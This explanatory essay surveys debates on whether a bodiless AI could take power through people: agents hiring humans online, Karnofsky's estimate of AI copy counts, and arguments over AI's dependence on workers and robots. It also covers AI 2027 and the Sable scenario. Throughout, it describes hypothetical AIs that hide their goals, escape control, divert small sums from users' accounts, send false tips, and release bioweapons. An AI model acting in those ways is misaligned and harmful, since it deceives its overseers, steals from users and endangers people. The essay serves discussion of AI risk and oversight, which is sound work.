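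The jobs are mostly small and a little silly. Semafor mentions counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer when it was running low. The company also describes more serious work in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, such as collecting data for robotics firms and running an AI-managed laundromat. At the badminton rate, $1 million buys 10,000 hours, or five working years instead of 25.

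By July, RentAHuman said that more than 776,000 people had signed up, but sign-ups are a poor measure of work done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter spent two days in February trying to earn money on the site and made nothing. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that a $40 errand to a post office drew 30 applicants and still went undone. Semafor counted just over 11,000 job ads. The site seems to have far more people willing to work for an AI than work for them to do. This is good evidence for Alexander's claim that human proxies would be easy to find, at least for harmless errands.

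The agents on the site usually work for a developer or company that connected them to it and supplies the money. Payments were in cryptocurrency at first, but by July they ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The Iranian lawyer who wrote for JURIST signed up and found that the site's paid tasks were not available in his country. If a payment system can shut out a lawyer because of where he lives, it can probably shut out an AI that somebody has identified as dangerous. But an agent that uses a respectable customer's account is hard to identify, because it looks like the customer.

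### Agents with other people's accounts

Businesses and ordinary users can give an AI access to such accounts for convenience. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run a whole company, with access to its email, phone, browser and banking. Slashdot described it as a research preview with a waiting list. On a smaller scale, personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

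These agents make the missing bank account much less important, since an AI doesn't need its own if millions of people let it use theirs. The sums are modest, and users can read their statements, cancel a card or disconnect the agent. But suppose a misaligned AI ran as the agent for 10 million people and diverted $1 from each. It would have $10 million, enough to pay for 250 years of full-time work at $20 an hour, and few people would miss the dollar. Banks look for such patterns, though, so somebody would notice sooner or later, and the money would have to end up in someone's account.

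An AI can also get people to act without paying them. If an AI agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website and detectives believed it, they might knock on an innocent person's door, at the city's expense. But police have little reason to trust a stranger's tip by itself, and they might well dismiss it as spam.

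## Later versions of the argument, and the objection that AI needs people to keep it running

The AIs that run shops and hire people by the task are ordinary commercial models, but the machine in Alexander's FAQ was far more intelligent than any human. Anyone who doubts that such a machine will ever exist can dismiss most of what he wrote about it. Several later writers have tried to make the case with AIs only about as capable as people.

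Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published the best-known later version of the argument in 2022. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he put aside why AIs would attack anyone and asked whether they would win if they all did so together. He told readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. Most of us would find this alarming, even though their bodies would be no use to them here. Karnofsky thought a large population of disembodied AIs should alarm us for the same reason.

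This works better than Alexander's lion analogy because the reader doesn't have to guess what a mind far beyond ours might come up with. We already know roughly what skilled people can do online, such as trading shares, writing software, hiring contractors and lying about who they are.

### Several hundred million copies

The comparison depends on there being a very large number of AIs. Karnofsky estimated that number from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and supposed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 per second. Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. So whoever trained the AI could use the same amount of computing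 to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so 300 million copies would equal about 6% of that number, within Karnofsky's range of 5 to 10%. They would also outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could bring their number into the billions.

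This is a 2022 estimate for a machine that didn't exist, and the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. Karnofsky noted, though, that the report's central figures would have given more copies.

José Luis Ricón objected in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) that Karnofsky had left out memory. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took up 350 gigabytes. If OpenAI trained it on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each, as Ricón supposed, those chips could hold only about 90 copies, whereas he got 125,000 by counting calculations alone. But 90 is too low as a count of workers, because one copy can handle many conversations at once, which is how AI companies serve so many customers. Ricón didn't think the number of workers mattered much. He would worry about even a single system with enough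 speed, memory and skill at planning.

Karnofsky called his main point unoriginal and cited earlier versions about superintelligence by Bostrom and on the blog Wait But Why. He didn't name Alexander, so there's no good reason to think he got the point from Alexander. Ricón quoted Alexander's description of buzzes and hums that hypnotize anyone who hears them, but as an example of what puts readers off. He assumed instead that an AI could manipulate people only as well as the best human con artist, and he still thought it could be dangerous. He added that the same AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and not much in 17th-century London. This supports Alexander's point that a lone AI gets its power from the civilization around it.

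The 2023 LessWrong post *Memetic Judo #2* also avoids assuming superintelligence, because every extra assumption gives a doubter something to reject. Its one-line comparison with a dictator doesn't credit Alexander, and adds that the dictator "could not invade other countries on his own".

Karnofsky's comparison has a gap, however. The people on the other planet grow their own food and have their own power stations, but the AIs would run on servers that we house and repair. The doubter in *Memetic Judo #2* argues that an AI probably wouldn't turn against us while it needed people to look after its servers and power supply.

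### The people who keep the servers running

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this objection in 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that few if any robots could repair power lines and underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace broken servers, so an AI that killed the people who do these jobs would soon lose its electricity.

The research group AI Impacts went through the details the same year. Power plants and the grid have many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it from other engineers, and companies that have tried to copy this expertise have found it hard. An AI that killed everyone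 tomorrow would therefore destroy itself too, and AI Impacts thought an AI with long-term goals would want to avoid that.

The AI could learn to do all this first, but it would have to practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip plant much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also try to win over everyone with the relevant skills, but that is much harder than winning over a few carefully chosen people. One reader complained that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve these problems from the AI's side. That seems fair, since an AI could at least stockpile chips and run fewer copies of itself to make them last, though it would still need electricity.

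In the comments under his article, Lee also responded directly to Karnofsky. He considered an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants to build an army. In most rich countries, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the CEO and hear what the factory is for. The factory workers would figure out what they were making, and some of them would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would have to build ports and airports before it could build factories, and the US would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy weapons needed to win a world war. Lee admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't.

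These are good reasons to think an AI would struggle to build an army in secret, but they are weaker against an AI that people already take orders from. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers follow a computer's instructions when they take items off shelves and pack them, so a rogue AI that got into the system could have anything shipped anywhere. Lee liked the example but didn't see how it would lead to taking over the world.

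### An AI could have power and still need people

Hitler couldn't have run a power station, and he depended on miners, farmers and railwaymen for everything he did, but this didn't make him harmless. Similarly, depending on people would delay the point at which an AI could do without them, but wouldn't stop it from gaining power through them.

Cotra separates self-sufficiency from takeover in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach this point before they could kill everyone without dooming themselves. But she thought they might plausibly take over the world and keep control of it earlier, while people still did essential physical work for them.

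Lee accepts part of this. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discussed a society where an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace the people, but he hoped nobody would put up with it.

He also thought it would probably take tens of millions of people. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the machines can't. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. She wants researchers to track this number, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

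An AI wouldn't have to hire the tens of millions of people needed to keep it running, because most of them already have these jobs. The power company pays an electrician to repair the line to a data center, and she'll repair it even if the AI inside is misaligned, as long as she doesn't know. The AI couldn't hire that many people with money it made online. At $20 an hour, 20 million full-time workers would cost $800 billion a year, about ten times what Nakamoto's coins are worth.

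A worker who knew what she was helping an AI do could refuse. Workers and officials in Berlin brought down Kapp in 1920 by refusing to work for him, and they could do it because everyone knew who he was and what he had done. So an AI's dependence on people protects them fairly well if it seizes power openly, but much less well if it hides what it's doing or has persuaded them that it's on their side.

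### How long AI will need human hands

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this protection will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He thinks there's less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra says companies now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Some finished a half-marathon in 2025. Lee says dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Cotra suspects that the robots' bodies are less of a problem than their brains, which are improving along with the rest of AI.

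If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after ten years. Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate that trend if everyone agreed the robots were good enough. He said manufacturing is predictable once it takes off, but repairs are harder to predict. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it. He has seen something similar with sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. When he wrote about them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

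Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a human for the rest, which would be very profitable but still leave AI dependent on people. Cotra makes the same point about farming in another post on Planned Obsolescence. Tractors have made farmers enormously more productive, but output would fall by 100% if all the farmers stopped work today. The last few percent of the work matters far more to an AI that wants to get rid of people than to a company that wants to cut costs. Lee's forecast seems more plausible for robots that can do every job in the supply chain, but Cotra's worry about a shrinking number of essential people doesn't depend on anyone building such robots.

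### Scenarios in which people build the robots

In April 2025, Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and several others published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose plot includes the dependence problem. In the darker of its two endings, the US and China are racing, and the American government keeps trusting an AI that hides its real goals. The government sets up special economic zones with little red tape, where people build factories and robots for the AI. The AI waits until the robots can take over the work, then releases a bioweapon that kills most humans, and armed drones hunt down the survivors, as Prospect describes.

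This deals with most of Lee's obstacles. Nobody has to hide the factories, and local officials don't question them, because the AI's army officially belongs to the United States. Alexander discussed the zones again in *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025), as one way a superintelligence could automate the physical economy quickly. But the scenario requires the AI to hide its goals from its makers during all this. Its dependence on people makes that period longer, which gives them more time to catch it.

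The chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how an AI could threaten us while "stuck inside a computer", as the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, puts it. The answer is much like Alexander's. People have hands, and an AI can get them to do physical work by paying or tricking them. In the book's main scenario, an AI called Sable escapes its company's control, gets money online and works through people who mostly don't know what they are working for. Because it still needs people, it doesn't kill everyone at once. It releases a virus that causes cancer, and people give AI more computing power in the hope of finding cures. Alexander's experts at the cave also wanted a cure for cancer, but Sable creates the demand for one.

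A review in Lawfare said that the book hadn't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A scenario can't settle that question, because its writer decides which plans work, but it can show that a plan doesn't fail at an obvious point, such as the AI's lack of a body. The Sable story does this reasonably well.

### Keeping AI away from the machinery

If AI will need people to do physical work for decades, people could try to keep it that way, as Lee favors. He agreed with a reader that we'd be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned on us, and concluded that we should keep it out of weapons and key infrastructure. He thought this was a better response than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

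Other readers of Understanding AI suggested rules for robots. One wanted repair robots to take orders only from an on-site operator, who might control up to ten. Another replied that it would be simpler to ban robots with human-level dexterity, because inspectors can check for dexterity more easily than for a wireless connection. He admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost. It would also have to apply worldwide, since any country that broke it would gain an advantage.

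Alexander argued in the FAQ that an AI isolated in an airtight cave would be safe but useless. Lee's proposal is less extreme, because an AI that writes software but is kept away from power stations is still very useful. But Alexander's argument still partly applies, because each restriction gives up something people want. Chipmakers, for example, have strong reasons to automate their plants, and Cotra expects them to race to do it as soon as they can.

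### Power that people hand over willingly

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, Alexander imagined AIs that didn't need to escape. In this world there is no sudden jump to superintelligence, and millions of people get assistants as smart as the smartest humans. (CCF stands for the Compute-Centric Framework, researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of fast but continuous progress.) The AIs do the thinking, and human workers might lose their jobs, or companies might want more of them to carry out the AIs' ideas physically. Companies then build automated factories because people have become the bottleneck.

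In some of these stories, people know the AIs are misaligned and employ them anyway. Alexander compares them to medieval lords, who didn't think their serfs loved them but expected them to keep working. Rivalry makes it hard to stop relying on the AIs. Native American leaders who were losing a civil war sometimes offered the British a foothold in return for military help, so the other side made a deal with the French, and after enough of these deals Europeans owned the country. The US and China might similarly give AIs one important job after another, each afraid of falling behind. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, criticizes Karnofsky's version for leaving out this kind of competition between countries. Competition could lead one country to sabotage another's AI, but in Alexander's version it mainly gives both countries a reason to hand more jobs to AIs.

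"There doesn't have to be any moment the AIs 'go rogue'", Alexander wrote. This is a large change from the FAQ, where an AI spread a virus and took control of the missiles. The newer story is more believable because it involves no hacking or hypnotic hums, and a government or company might take each step for ordinary reasons. But the people handing these jobs to AIs can also stop, at least at first, while the victims of the virus had no such choice.

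Stopping is harder when nobody notices that they have handed over power. Suppose a bank lets an AI decide who gets a mortgage. The bank has only handed over a task, but if every bank does the same, AI decides who in the country can borrow to buy a house, though nobody voted for that. Parliament could still pass a law to take the decision back, unless its members and their advisers had come to rely on the same AI to tell them whether to do so.
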